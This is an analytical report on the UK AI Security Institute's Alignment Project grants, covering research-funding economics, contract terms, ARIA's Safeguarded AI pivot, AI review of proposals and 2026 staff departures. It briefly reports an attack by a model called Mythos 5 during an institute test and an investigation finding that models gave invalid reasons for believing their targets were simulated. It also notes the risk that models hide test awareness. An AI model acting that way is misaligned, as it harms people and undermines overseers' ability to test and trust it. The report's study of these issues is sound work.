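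UK AISI could find out more about its own grants quite cheaply by asking the shortlisted teams it turned down whether they went ahead with their projects, and who paid. It rejected 41 of the 101 shortlisted proposals, some probably for lack of money. That is too few for a study like Jacob and Lefgren's, which needed thousands of applicants to detect a 7% difference. But if 30 of the 41 went ahead on much the same scale, the grants probably made little difference to the weaker winners either. If only five did, the case for another round would be much stronger.

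## Who controls the research agenda

The Alignment Project drew some economists and physicists into alignment research, so it influenced what they studied as well as how much they could get done. UK AISI can steer grantees through its published priorities, its sponsors' advice and the terms of its contracts.

### When freedom costs less than direction

*Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation* (Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein, 2008) uses a mathematical model to examine when it is worth paying researchers extra to follow instructions. The paper is about universities and companies, but a government faces a similar choice between funding academics and directing its own staff. The model assumes that scientists accept lower pay in return for choosing their own work. As evidence, the paper cites a study of newly qualified biologists with several job offers, which found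 pay differences of roughly 20% to 30% between jobs with and without this freedom.

In the model, an idea has to pass through several stages before it yields a product. At each stage, a scientist can follow a "practical" strategy, which may take the idea to the next stage, or an "alternative" one, which can't advance it but may be more interesting. Neither the scientist nor the employer knows which strategy the scientist will prefer until the work begins. The last column of the table gives invented values for a project with two stages.

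| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *V* | Value of the finished product | £600,000 |
| *p* | Chance that the practical strategy succeeds at one stage | 0.5 |
| *α* | Chance that a scientist prefers the practical strategy | 0.75 |
| *R* | Pay the scientist could get in another profession | £60,000 |
| *z* | Extra pay that makes up for following the less attractive strategy | £160,000 |

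A university pays *R* and lets scientists choose their strategy. A company always insists on the practical strategy, so it has to pay an extra (1 − *α*)*z* to compensate scientists for the risk that they will dislike the work. At the final stage, the company expects to gain *pV* − *R* − (1 − *α*)*z*, and the university expects to gain *αpV* − *R*. The company does better if *pV* > *z*.

The same condition applies at earlier stages, except that the expected gain from continuing replaces *V*. This gain is smaller than *V* because the later stages cost money and may fail. Directing the research is therefore harder to justify the earlier a project is.

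In the example, a free scientist costs £60,000 and a directed one costs £100,000.

| Stage | Value of success | Expected gain with direction | Expected gain with freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second (final) | £600,000 | £200,000 | £165,000 |
| First | £200,000 | £0 | £15,000 |

At the final stage, enough money depends on success to justify paying £40,000 to make sure the scientist does the useful work. At the first stage, success is worth only the £200,000 that the project can expect to gain from the second stage, which is too little to justify paying the same £40,000. The best plan is therefore to leave the scientist alone at first and give instructions later.

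Giving scientists freedom isn't always better at early stages, though. Aghion and colleagues show that a free scientist can be worth funding at an earlier stage than a directed one only if *αz* > *R*, meaning that the free scientist's pay is less than *α* times the directed scientist's. If directed scientists are paid 25% more, about the middle of the range for the biologists, free scientists would have to choose the practical strategy more than 80% of the time. So a funder that leaves researchers alone needs people whose interests already match its own.

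A grant competition can find researchers who already want to work on alignment, because applicants say what they want to do before they get any money. In the model, nobody knows in advance what researchers want to work on. But applicants who were already keen to work on alignment are also the most likely to have done so without a grant, so funding the researchers who need the least direction may add the least.

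The model also differs from a government institute in that the company manager knows which strategy is practical, whereas nobody knows which approach to alignment will work. A manager who directs ten people towards the wrong method wastes ten salaries. One extension of the model is closer to a research institute, because the manager has to spend effort to find out which strategy is better and otherwise leaves the scientist alone.

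A junior UK AISI researcher costs about as much as a university postdoctoral researcher, so it isn't clear that the institute pays extra to control what its researchers work on. Its staff accept less than AI companies would pay them, and the alignment team has chosen many of its own problems.

The model has no deadline either. If very capable AI systems arrive within a few years, money saved on wages can't recover a year that a scientist spends on an interesting side issue. But a side issue may turn out to matter. When Aghion and colleagues allowed the alternative strategy to start new lines of research, leaving scientists free for longer became worthwhile.

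### How the Alignment Project steered applicants

Aghion and colleagues found that weak incentives can improve on complete freedom. A small reward persuades scientists to switch topics if they only slightly prefer other work, but persuading everyone takes a reward so large that it would be cheaper to employ them and tell them what to do.

The Alignment Project's list of research priorities gave academics a weak incentive to work on them, since ignoring the list only lowered their chance of a grant. UK AISI's alignment team filled the list with areas it thought were underrated. UK AISI arranged the questions by discipline, roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical, so a complexity theorist could find the alignment questions in complexity theory without first reading about neural networks or economics.

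Applicants still had a wide choice of topics. The fund's two challenges, alignment and control, cover most technical work on AI safety. UK AISI also invited proposals on problems missing from its own list, and referred applicants to lists by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research for more ideas. It told applicants it had no preference between theory and experiments. Non-technical projects were eligible, as were projects that investigated new threats instead of defences.

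Although the rules were open, subjects on the institute's list of priorities had an advantage. Relevance to those priorities was one of the five criteria that every proposal had to meet. The Research Sponsors who reviewed the outlines worked for the institute that had written the list, and they had little time to be persuaded by an unfamiliar subject. An applicant with a new question also had to use part of the 500-word problem statement to explain why it mattered, which left less room to describe the method than an applicant with a listed question had.

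A small team decided which areas other people had "underrated", and some of its longest lists of questions were about debate, its own speciality. Steering researchers towards neglected areas is a good use of public money if the team is right about them, but if it is wrong, dozens of university groups will have spent a year or two on the wrong areas.

The sponsors could also influence the research while working with shortlisted teams, by suggesting a different scope or method. Applicants were free to refuse, but few people seeking £450,000 will refuse many suggestions from the organisation that runs the competition, even when they know that an independent panel will make the recommendation.

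The other funders also had some control. Canada, for example, paid only for Canadian research, and UK AISI warned applicants that some partners might use their own scoring methods as well as the five common criteria. Partners with different preferences can protect unusual projects that reach the shortlist, but separate scoring also lets each partner direct its money to research that suits it. UK AISI hasn't made it easy to judge how much this happened, because applicants didn't know in advance which partner might fund them or how it would score proposals.

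### What the contract allows

Researchers who win a grant don't all sign the same contract. DSIT, which paid for some of the projects, published a template for its own agreements and warned that other partners might set different terms. A researcher's freedom during the project could therefore depend on which partner funds it.

DSIT's template has a payment table with a row for each month, up to six, where the parties enter what the researchers will deliver and how much they will receive. The department reviews the grant every month. The template names a research lead at UK AISI as the grant manager, so the person handling the contract day to day should understand the science.

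Milestones in a funding agreement keep outside researchers to the agreed plan, but they give the funder less control over the agenda than they seem to, because the funder can't easily change the plan without both sides first agreeing on new deliverables.

The template also lets DSIT end an agreement that nobody has broken ("termination for convenience") with 30 working days' notice, or about six weeks, down from three months. This weakens one of the main arguments for funding academics. In the model by Aghion and colleagues, universities are valuable because they can promise scientists not to interfere, but a funder that can leave within six weeks can't promise much. Researchers have to trust that DSIT will use this power rarely. It has good reason to be careful, since the best applicants could go elsewhere next time.

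UK AISI told applicants that any restrictions on publication would depend on the project and on who was funding it. Companies that received venture capital might have commercial secrets to protect. The institute advised researchers to check with their sponsor if they expected to publish. An academic would probably find this answer unsettling, because universities hire and promote people largely based on their publications, and a student whose thesis depends on a paper can't wait long for permission.

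The funder has good reasons to see some results before publication. For example, a paper on how models detect tests could help a developer train a model to hide that it has noticed one. So far, funded researchers have published critical findings within a year, which suggests that UK AISI hasn't used its discretion to suppress unwelcome results. But a simple rule would help, such as letting the funder see papers 30 days in advance and object only on security grounds.

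The terms on intellectual property are clearer. Researchers own what they produce with the money and can license it to others, but the Alignment Project gets a free, worldwide, non-exclusive licence to use it. The project can pass its rights on to third parties and apparently keeps them for good (the document calls the licence "irrecoverable", presumably meaning irrevocable). If a university team wrote a tool for detecting test awareness, UK AISI could use it on unreleased models and let an AI company use it too. The licence matters most for software that a team doesn't release.

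The licence covers only what the researchers produce. It gives UK AISI no say in what they study next, and having that say may be worth more than the tool.

### What it takes to make scientists change subject

Several of these powers depend on researchers changing subjects to get funding. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers 2020) tests whether they do, using NIH data. The NIH lets medical researchers propose their own topics, but it also issues calls for research on particular ones. Myers estimated how scientists responded to these calls and how much money it took to attract those who worked on something else.

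The study covered 2002 to 2009 and measured how close each scientist was to a topic by comparing the words in the scientist's earlier abstracts with those in the call, according to the American Council on Science and Health. Scientists strongly preferred calls that resembled their own work. Being among the 1% of scientists closest to a topic affected applications about 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile, according to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020). More money also attracted more applicants, but it mattered much less than similarity.

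In the abstract of an early draft, quoted by the economics blog Marginal Revolution in *The elasticity of science* (2018), Myers estimated that getting a scientist to change direction by one standard deviation took a fourfold increase in funding, or another $1 million a year. A standard deviation measures the typical spread in how closely scientists' work matches a call, and Myers described a move of this size as a small difference. In the published abstract, Myers omits the figure and writes only that even a small change takes "a substantial amount of funding". The $1 million is therefore best treated as a rough guide.

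At that price, moving 60 scientists into alignment research would cost $60 million a year, far more than the Alignment Project had for its entire first round. Yet economists and physicists did apply, and some of them won funding. One reason is that the fund could look for the few people in each discipline who were curious about the problem or already close to it, such as specialists in mechanism design, instead of having to move the average scientist.

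A theorist can also change subject more easily than a medical researcher, who may need new equipment, new samples and a different team. An economist needs to read a new literature and persuade a few students to do the same, which still takes months.

Myers's results also suggest why listing questions for each discipline was a good idea. If scientists respond much more to a topic's similarity to their own work than to money, a funder can gain a lot by showing them how close its problems are to theirs. Writing such a list takes staff time but costs far less than raising every grant by $1 million.

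The risk is that applicants change only their vocabulary. A researcher can add "AI agents" to the title of a project on auctions and leave the work largely unchanged. A specialist sponsor is more likely to notice this than a general research council, although three weeks of discussion may not be enough to redesign the project.

In the published paper, Myers also estimated how productive the grants were and found that more productive scientists pursued the targeted ones, which may more than make up for the extra cost. A fund with a narrow subject can therefore be a reasonable choice if it attracts good people and its managers don't expect money alone to draw them from distant fields.

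### How closely to watch

Once research has started, a funder has to decide how much failure and how many changes of direction to tolerate. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, compared two groups of American life scientists. The first group had appointments from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large private charity that funds people instead of projects, usually for five years at a time. HHMI tolerates early failure and lets researchers change direction. The second group relied on ordinary NIH grants, which were usually shorter, had goals fixed in advance and were hard to renew without early results.

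HHMI chooses scientists who are already very successful, so simply comparing them with other scientists would overstate the benefit of its funding. Azoulay and colleagues therefore compared HHMI scientists with NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. They gave more weight to the prizewinners whose earlier records most resembled those of the HHMI scientists.

The HHMI scientists published 39% more papers than the comparison would predict, and 96% more papers in the most-cited 1%. They also moved into new topics more often and published more papers that attracted fewer citations than anything they had written before the appointment. This pattern is what one would expect from scientists who are free to take risks.

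The study can't show that freedom alone caused the difference. HHMI scientists also had generous funding and a prestigious appointment, both of which attract good students. HHMI may also have chosen scientists whose promise didn't yet show in their publication records. But money or talent alone can't easily explain why HHMI scientists had both more big successes and more failures.

Monthly deliverables seem stricter than even the NIH's approach. A researcher who has to report progress every month will tend to choose work that produces monthly results, such as testing another model. A proof may show no visible progress for half a year and then suddenly work. The Alignment Project set out to attract theorists, so its payment terms were a poor fit for some of the people it most wanted. The ELLIS Institute's two-year grant was a better model, at least in length.

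UK AISI couldn't copy HHMI exactly, however. HHMI is happy if a scientist drops one disease and makes a discovery about another, but an alignment fund would gain little from a grantee who moved back to particle physics, even if they made a brilliant discovery there. The evidence from both studies is compatible with choosing the subject and the people carefully, then giving the researchers two or three years with few checks. But AI changes so quickly that two years may be too long to leave anyone alone.

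### ARIA's programme directors

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), the British research funder behind the £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, tries to address this problem by keeping more control over outside work. It puts a programme director in charge of a set of projects for a fixed term. ARIA (2026) argues that the time limit forces directors to cut projects that aren't working. Carolan, the director of a £69 million programme on brain disorders, said in Times Higher Education (*Amid funding discord, how will we know if Aria is hitting the right notes*) that he sets milestones early and asks teams whether they are willing to change course if the science fails.

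ARIA's *Individual Grant Funding Letter* (2024), a template for grants to individuals, gives the agency unusually direct legal control over a project. ARIA reviews the project every quarter and can then raise or cut the grant, redefine the outputs or end the agreement. Recipients need written permission to change the project themselves, and they may not unreasonably refuse a change that ARIA requests. They must meet ARIA's staff where they do the work, whereas the Alignment Project doesn't require lab visits. But they have more certainty than the Alignment Project's grantees about ownership and publication. They own their results and must publish or report publicly within 18 months of the project's end unless there is a good reason to wait.

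Safeguarded AI shows how a director can use this control. David Dalrymple, its first director, wanted to put a "gatekeeper" between an AI system and the world. If an AI system proposed a way to balance an electricity grid, software would check the proposal against a mathematical model of the grid and a precise statement of what counts as safe before anyone used it. The AI system would have to supply a proof that its plan met the safety requirements, such as keeping the chance of a blackout below a set limit.

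The original programme had three parts: building the mathematical tools, training AI systems to use them, and trying the whole method in areas such as energy and clinical trials. For the second part, ARIA (2025) planned to give £18 million to a single organisation, with applications due by 1 October 2025. It had already funded up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*, but others could also apply.

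Shortly before the deadline, Dalrymple told two colleagues that he would probably select nobody. AI companies' models had improved faster than he expected, and he now thought they would soon be able to do much of what the £18 million was meant to achieve. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he recalled that it hadn't occurred to him that he could cancel the competition so late. ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping it immediately, and the chief executive agreed.

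ARIA moved the £18 million, about 30% of the programme's budget, into the mathematical tools. It later also dropped the planned second phase of the applications work and turned to cybersecurity, opening a new call for proposals. Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser (ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes both changes).

The decision looks sensible in hindsight. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan from May 2026, Ammann cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line biology toolkit without help, a job estimated to take a human engineer two to 17 weeks. Progress on this scale makes it doubtful that a separate £18 million team could have kept up with the companies, although writing software isn't the same as proving that it is safe.

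But the teams that had spent months on proposals lost their chance at the grant, and future applicants may wonder whether ARIA will change its plans while they are writing theirs. Ammann explains that the programme's purpose changed to making society more resilient because international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. Researchers who saw gatekeepers as a promising way to control powerful AI might reasonably regard that as a loss. One director and a few executives could decide so quickly that people outside ARIA had little opportunity to argue.

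Even here, ARIA stopped a competition rather than a running project. It let the first-phase applications projects finish as planned and left the contracts for the mathematical tools unchanged. By September 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* marked at least seven of the theory projects as closed, without giving reasons. They may have reached their end dates. The Safeguarded AI case is therefore good evidence that a director can quickly redirect uncommitted money, but weak evidence that directors often override researchers mid-project.

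### What a funder gives up

The next table compares who makes the main decisions about a piece of research. The Alignment Project column describes grants under DSIT's template, except in the publication and ownership rows, which give the fund's general terms.

| Decision | In-house research | Alignment Project grant | ARIA grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| General subject | The institute | UK AISI and its partners | The programme director |
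| Exact question | The institute, often at a researcher's suggestion | The applicant, with a sponsor's advice | The applicant, within the director's plan |
| New direction midway | A manager, within days | Needs new deliverables | ARIA can request it after a quarterly review |
| Early end | A manager can move staff to other work | 30 working days' notice | ARIA can end the grant after a review |
| Publication | The institute | Depends on the project and funder | Required within 18 months, with exceptions |
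| Ownership | The Crown | The researchers, with a free licence for the fund | The researchers |

UK AISI keeps a lot of control over the research it funds through grants. It chooses the subject, helps shape the proposal and can use the results. On paper, DSIT can also end a grant faster than a department could usually dismiss a permanent civil servant.

A grant-maker can end a project, but it can't move the same researchers to a different question, and this is the main thing it gives up by not doing the work in-house. If UK AISI drops an in-house project, its researchers can start on a more urgent one the next morning, as they did after the Mythos 5 incident. If it ends a grant, it keeps the unspent money but has to find other people, who then have to learn the subject.

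A funder can make up for some of this by not committing all its money at once. ARIA could change course easily because it hadn't yet awarded the £18 million. The Alignment Project spread £27 million over 60 projects, which protects it if any one approach fails, but it awarded all of it in a single round. UK AISI therefore needed a second round to act on anything it had learned since it wrote its priorities in July 2025, and that round did not open in the summer of 2026.

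## What expertise grant-making needs, and what happened when UK staff left

UK AISI could have made good use of a second round only if it still employed people who had learned from the first. They would have needed to know which of the 60 projects were going well, which original questions had turned out to be badly posed, and which rejected applicants deserved another look, and published papers contain little of this information.

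### Why a funder needs its own researchers

Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal explained the general problem in *Absorptive Capacity* (1990), a paper about companies. They argued that a company's research maintains its absorptive capacity, which is its ability to use discoveries made elsewhere, as well as producing inventions. Economists had mostly considered only the inventions. A chemical company with no biologists could subscribe to every journal on gene editing and still not know which paper mattered. Understanding new work also depends on knowing earlier work, so a company that drops out of a fast-moving field may fall so far behind that it no longer notices what it is missing.

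Cohen and Levinthal added that an organisation doesn't automatically know what its employees know. Somebody has to understand outside research well enough to explain it to colleagues, who have to know enough to follow.

To write a call for proposals, a government institute that gives grants needs staff who can turn a broad goal into a specific research question. For example, an official with no scientific training could ask for research on making AI honest, but only somebody who knows both complexity theory and debate as an alignment method can turn that request into a question a complexity theorist would want to work on.

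Judging proposals takes similar knowledge. Irving told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, how OpenAI researchers discovered obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither debater can find. Beth Barnes ran experiments in which people debated physics questions in front of a judge who hadn't seen them. The researchers fixed several other problems with the rules but got stuck on this one. A reviewer who knows this history will ask how a new proposal deals with obfuscated arguments and is less likely to be impressed by a plan that has already failed.

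The institute also has to use the results. The AI Security Institute told applicants to its Challenge Fund that their research could inform its model tests and policy advice, but that only happens if someone on the staff reads the research and sees a use for it. For example, a tester who had read the study of alignment midtraining would stop relying on conversation to check whether training had worked.

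Expert staff can also present outside researchers' findings to governments that the researchers can't easily reach. Irving said in the same interview that governments sometimes listen only to other governments. UK AISI could present its own research alongside work by nonprofits such as METR and Apollo Research, and foreign officials took the combined research more seriously than they would have taken the nonprofits' work alone. He advises other countries' institutes to do some research to build technical capacity, but not to try to test models for every risk as UK AISI does.

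A funder doesn't necessarily have to employ researchers. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council gives out far more money than UK AISI, and it mostly asks academics to judge the proposals. That works well in chemistry, where a funder can find hundreds of qualified reviewers who haven't applied. Alignment is a much smaller field, and many of the people who could judge a proposal are applicants themselves, work with the applicants or work for an AI company. What outside reviewers learn also doesn't help the institute use the results, because they don't work there.

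### How much expert time the first round took

UK AISI hasn't published how many hours its staff spent on the Alignment Project, so the figures in the table are rough estimates. They are based on an assumed 37.5-hour week and 44 working weeks a year.

| Task | Assumption | Hours | Full-time researchers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing outlines | 800 outlines, one reader, 20 minutes each | 267 | 7 for a week |
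| Helping with full proposals | 101 teams, 8 hours each | 808 | 7 for three weeks |
| Following the projects | 60 projects, 3 hours a month each | 2,160 a year | 1.3 all year |

The outlines were up to 1,200 words long, so 20 minutes is enough to read one, look up a paper or two and write a few comments. UK AISI had planned about a week between the deadline and the results. If two people read each outline, UK AISI would have needed 14 researchers for that week, although any early outlines would have spread the work out.

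The three hours a month for each project cover the call with the team, reading its progress report and dealing with any problems that come up afterwards. The calls alone would take less than half of one person's time, so most of this estimate depends on how carefully sponsors read the reports. The figures leave out the independent panel, the contracts and writing the call for proposals.

Together, the three tasks take about two years of one person's work. A mid-level researcher costs roughly £150,000 a year, including overheads, so this expert time costs about £300,000, or about 1% of the £27 million.

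Having enough experts available at the right moment is harder. An institute can't hire seven alignment researchers in September and let them go in October. UK AISI had enough experts available because it already employed people who did alignment research for the rest of the year. It advertised research and grant-making as one job. According to its *Research Manager* advertisement from 2025, the alignment team's new manager would lead complexity theorists, game theorists and machine learning researchers. The team would do its own research, recommend projects for funding and supervise the funded projects.

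This arrangement is efficient because the fund needs a lot of expertise for only a month or so, and the researchers can go back to their own work afterwards. But it also makes the institute's research and its grants depend on the same few people.

### Could AI models review the proposals?

If expert reviewers are scarce, a funder might want AI models to read some of the proposals. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research.

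They began with 93 proposals that researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and UK AISI had written for a fellowship programme. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, inferred what questions might have motivated these proposals and wrote new ones to answer them. Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, scored 135 of the new proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal, first alone and then again after discussing it in pairs.

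The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher scored the proposals at least two points apart and was strongly confident in both scores after the discussion. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experienced researchers would choose the same proposal 77% of the time.

The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose the same proposal 60% of the time, and the worst did so about 41% of the time. Random guessing would usually score between 40% and 60% on a test of this size, so Fable 5 did barely better than chance, and the other models' scores were all within that range.

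Some of the models' mistakes were quite basic. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question, despite instructions not to focus on that. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same one.

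Research on AI more generally has found similar weaknesses. In *rTaste* (2026), AI agents read a new paper and proposed five cheap follow-up experiments. The one they picked as best was not detectably better than the first one they wrote down. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared AI-written proposals with papers that people later published. Models often proposed the same topics but rarely the same concrete approaches, and expert reviewers marked their proposals down most on the chance of success.

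The human researchers' frequent disagreement is also a concern for a grant-maker. Before discussing the proposals, they agreed with one another only 53% of the time. After discussion, the researchers in one pair agreed with those in the other pair 49% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% when a researcher was strongly confident after the discussion, but this was the case in fewer than a fifth of comparisons. In the rest, a second pair of experts was about as likely to reverse the choice as to confirm it.

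Real applications are probably easier to judge than the proposals in the study, which all came from one model and had already passed several rounds of filtering, so few were obviously bad. The researchers also spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, half the time allowed in the estimate above. A reader of the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong thought this was too little for a considered opinion, and pointed out that the models had few resources too. The study measured agreement between experts, who could all be wrong about which project would succeed.

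Luck probably decided some of the places on the Alignment Project's shortlist. Sponsors could most likely recognise the best 50 outlines and the worst 400, but whether an outline ranked 101st or 110th may have depended on who read it. A fund could reduce the role of luck by asking reviewers how confident they are and giving a second reading to the outlines they are unsure about, which would take less time than reading everything twice.

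AI models could help with part of this even if they can't choose the winners. Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and sorted the reasons for disagreement. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, in 9% one didn't know about earlier work, and in 6% the text had confused both. A model that checked facts and searched for earlier papers might prevent many of these disagreements. The two most common kinds were about how the experiments would turn out (23%) and how to weigh importance, novelty and the chance of success (21%), and both require judgement, which the models did badly at.

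### What a sponsor learns from a project

Staff probably learn the most before the grants start. The sponsors read all the outlines, which gave them an unusually good picture of what people wanted to work on and who might be able to do it. Most of those ideas will never appear in a paper, because nobody funded them. Staff then learn more during the three weeks with each shortlisted team. For example, an alignment researcher who helps two economists adapt information design to AI systems will learn some information design.

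After that, a sponsor learns less each month but hears about results early. If a method for detecting test awareness fails in the third month, the sponsor may know a year before anyone publishes the result, and UK AISI can avoid building a test that relies on that method.

The skill of doing the work stays with the research team. A full-time researcher on a project works about 1,650 hours a year, while the sponsor spends perhaps 12 hours a year on the phone with the team. The sponsor can learn from those calls that a training run failed, but won't develop a sense of when one is about to fail.

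Irving and his colleagues started the nonprofit Resolution in 2026. In their launch post, they describe this kind of knowledge as judgement about which theorems to prove and which experiments to run, which people acquire through long experience and close mentorship. They think science moves fastest when talented researchers work in the same building and talk regularly. If separate organisations exchange ideas only every six months and superintelligence is a few years away, they will have only a handful of exchanges before it arrives.

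A monthly call is much better than that, though it connects each project to a sponsor and not to the other 59 projects. The founders also stood to benefit from this argument, because they were raising money for a large organisation. But some of them had just run a fund with 60 separate teams and chose a different arrangement for their own research, which is mild evidence that they had found the fund's too slow.

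What a sponsor learns also stays with that one person until they share it with colleagues. If the sponsor leaves, the institute keeps the progress reports and call notes but loses what only the sponsor remembered, such as why the team dropped its first idea or whether the principal investigator sounded worried.

### The departures of 2026

In the spring of 2026, Irving announced in *Reflections on AISI* that he would soon leave as chief scientist. He planned to start a nonprofit for alignment research and continue advising the institute. He was moving back to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons, and later told 80,000 Hours that it was better for his partner to be in the United States. He had enjoyed the job, and had found the institute less bureaucratic than DeepMind when he joined.

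The nonprofit launched in June as Sequent and later changed its name to Resolution. Three of its seven founders came from UK AISI: Irving, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, who had written the alignment team's account of how it chose its research problems. The other four came from Timaeus, a research group that uses singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics, to study how neural networks learn. More researchers from UK AISI's alignment team were to join them.

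Clark reported in the AI newsletter *Import AI 461* that the founders wanted 40 to 80 full-time staff within a couple of years and hoped to raise an initial $100 million to $150 million. Coefficient Giving gave them $160 million, more than four times what the Alignment Project had awarded in its first round.

Resolution's strategy differs from the one its founders followed in government. Irving described the alignment team's work at UK AISI as a bet on building up the field, whereas Resolution is "pivoting more to the machines". It will employ researchers but also spend heavily on AI systems that help prove theorems and run experiments. Its founders accept that models don't yet have the research judgement of the best people, and they aren't sure automation will work in time.

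In July, the government also disbanded DSIT, which had signed some of the Alignment Project's grants, and moved UK AISI to the centre of government. The attack by Mythos 5 during one of the institute's tests happened in the same month.

UK AISI had promised a second round of the Alignment Project for that summer. By August, it had changed the fund's website to say that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026. It expected to run further academic grant programmes and told researchers to watch its grants page, but gave no date, subject or budget for them.

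The institute's top leadership changed too. In September, the Cabinet Office announced that Jade Leung had been appointed Vice-Chair and would also advise the government's AI Taskforce on security (*Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). The two directors are now Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed the institute's November letter to the Prime Minister (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). All three have institute-wide roles.

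UK AISI doesn't appear to have said publicly who took over alignment research from Irving or who now supervises the 60 grants. In October, it was advertising for someone to lead a workstream in its alignment group and inviting research directors to get in touch. The job covers the risks of AI agents and ways to reduce them, which may mean the group is moving away from theory and towards work on incidents like the one in July. But one advertisement is weak evidence, and the institute could have been adding a post rather than filling a gap.

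UK AISI has continued to do alignment research. The investigation by Järviniemi and colleagues, which came out in October, four months after Resolution launched, found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets were simulated, and that models from other companies did similar things. But much of the investigation's team had previously worked on the Red Team's sabotage tests. The investigation is good evidence that UK AISI can still study how models behave, but weaker evidence that it can still judge a proposal in complexity theory.

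### Why the second round didn't open

The departures came just before the change of plan. UK AISI hasn't given a reason for the change, and the departures are one of several explanations that fit the timing.

| Possible reason | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Too few experts were left | The people who left had run the first round, and a new one would have needed about seven researchers at once | UK AISI still expected to run other academic grants, and it could have used outside reviewers |
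| The government reorganisation | DSIT closed in July and new officials had to take over its contracts | Plans for a summer round should have been well advanced by then |
| Lack of money | Irving was still appealing for funds for the first round in November 2025, and the Chancellor's extra £120 million came only in October 2026 | A smaller round was possible |
| Other work | Staff had 60 new projects to follow and an incident to investigate | Following the projects takes perhaps 1.3 full-time posts |
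| Waiting for results | Most projects had been running for well under a year | UK AISI already knew this would be the case when it promised a summer round |

The loss of staff probably contributed, since a smaller team that had just lost its leader would have had to write a call and read hundreds of outlines. It's much harder to say whether UK AISI would have gone ahead if the staff had stayed. The reorganisation alone might have delayed a round by several months, because new partners usually want to know who will sign the agreements and whose budget the money comes from.

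Cause and effect could also run the other way, since staff who knew that no second round was coming would have had less reason to stay. Irving's family reasons count against this in his case, but they don't explain why his colleagues left. The launch post gives a more positive motive, which is that no large organisation was working on the theory of alignment, and a bigger one could share ideas, security and computing costs across many approaches. That could have motivated them whatever happened to the fund.

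The reference to "further academic grant programs" also suggests that UK AISI was changing the form of its grants rather than ending them. For example, it might run a smaller competition on a narrower subject, which would need fewer reviewers.

### What the institute lost and what carried on

On one reading, these events show how easily a government institute can lose its expertise. The alignment team took years to assemble, and the launch of one nonprofit led its most senior scientist and at least two colleagues to leave at about the same time.

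They will be hard to replace. Irving told 80,000 Hours that UK AISI finds it much easier to hire talented junior researchers than senior ones, and that the juniors can benefit from the advice of more experienced people. The institute already stretches the civil service's pay rules. Its 2025 advertisement offered the most senior candidates £145,000, including a £76,230 allowance on top of the normal salary. Resolution can probably offer more, and Irving has promised theorists that it will pay them well.

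UK AISI's grants offered no protection against losing staff, because the people who left had been doing both the research and the grant-making. Splitting a budget between staff and grants doesn't spread an institute's risks if the same five or ten people write the research agenda, do the research and choose the projects, since losing some of them weakens all three at once.

On the other reading, the grants worked as they should, because the projects carried on. The agreements are with universities and nonprofits, which still employ their researchers. The midtraining study came out in September, after the departures, and the ELLIS Institute's grant runs for two years. If UK AISI had spent the £27 million on a large in-house alignment team, similar departures could have ended much of the research, or at least moved it to California.

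The projects still depend on the institute's staff, though less obviously. Somebody has to accept each month's report before a team gets paid, and any competent official could do that. But it takes an expert to notice when a team is meeting its milestones but learning nothing, or to agree that it should drop its original question. With less experienced sponsors, the grants could continue smoothly while teams got less useful advice, and outsiders wouldn't be able to tell for some time.

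The second reading fits the existing grants better, and the first fits any new ones. Supervision needs the fewest experts at any one time of the tasks in the estimate above, so the departures came at a fairly harmless time for the first round, whose projects were already chosen. They came at about the worst time for a second round, which was due to start that summer.

The institute can also still draw on some of the expertise it lost. Irving still advises it, some of Resolution's staff will work from London, and the nonprofit intends to publish quickly and openly, except for work that could be misused. Resolution may also make grants one day. It could then take over part of the Alignment Project's role. Experienced people would choose the projects, but no minister would answer to Parliament for their choices.

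Resolution could also make the remaining grants harder to run. Its founders acknowledge that the field is short of experienced researchers and that their hiring may worsen the shortage. The Alignment Project's grantees are among the people it could recruit. If a project's lead applicant takes a job at Resolution, UK AISI's rules end that project's agreement. Resolution doesn't plan to hire researchers who still need substantial mentoring, so it won't train many replacements for the people it hires.

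UK AISI could protect its next set of grants from staff departures by giving every project a second sponsor from a different team. If the second sponsors only joined the monthly calls, their work would add up to less than half of one post. The arrangement would help most if each project's two sponsors were unlikely to leave for the same employer.
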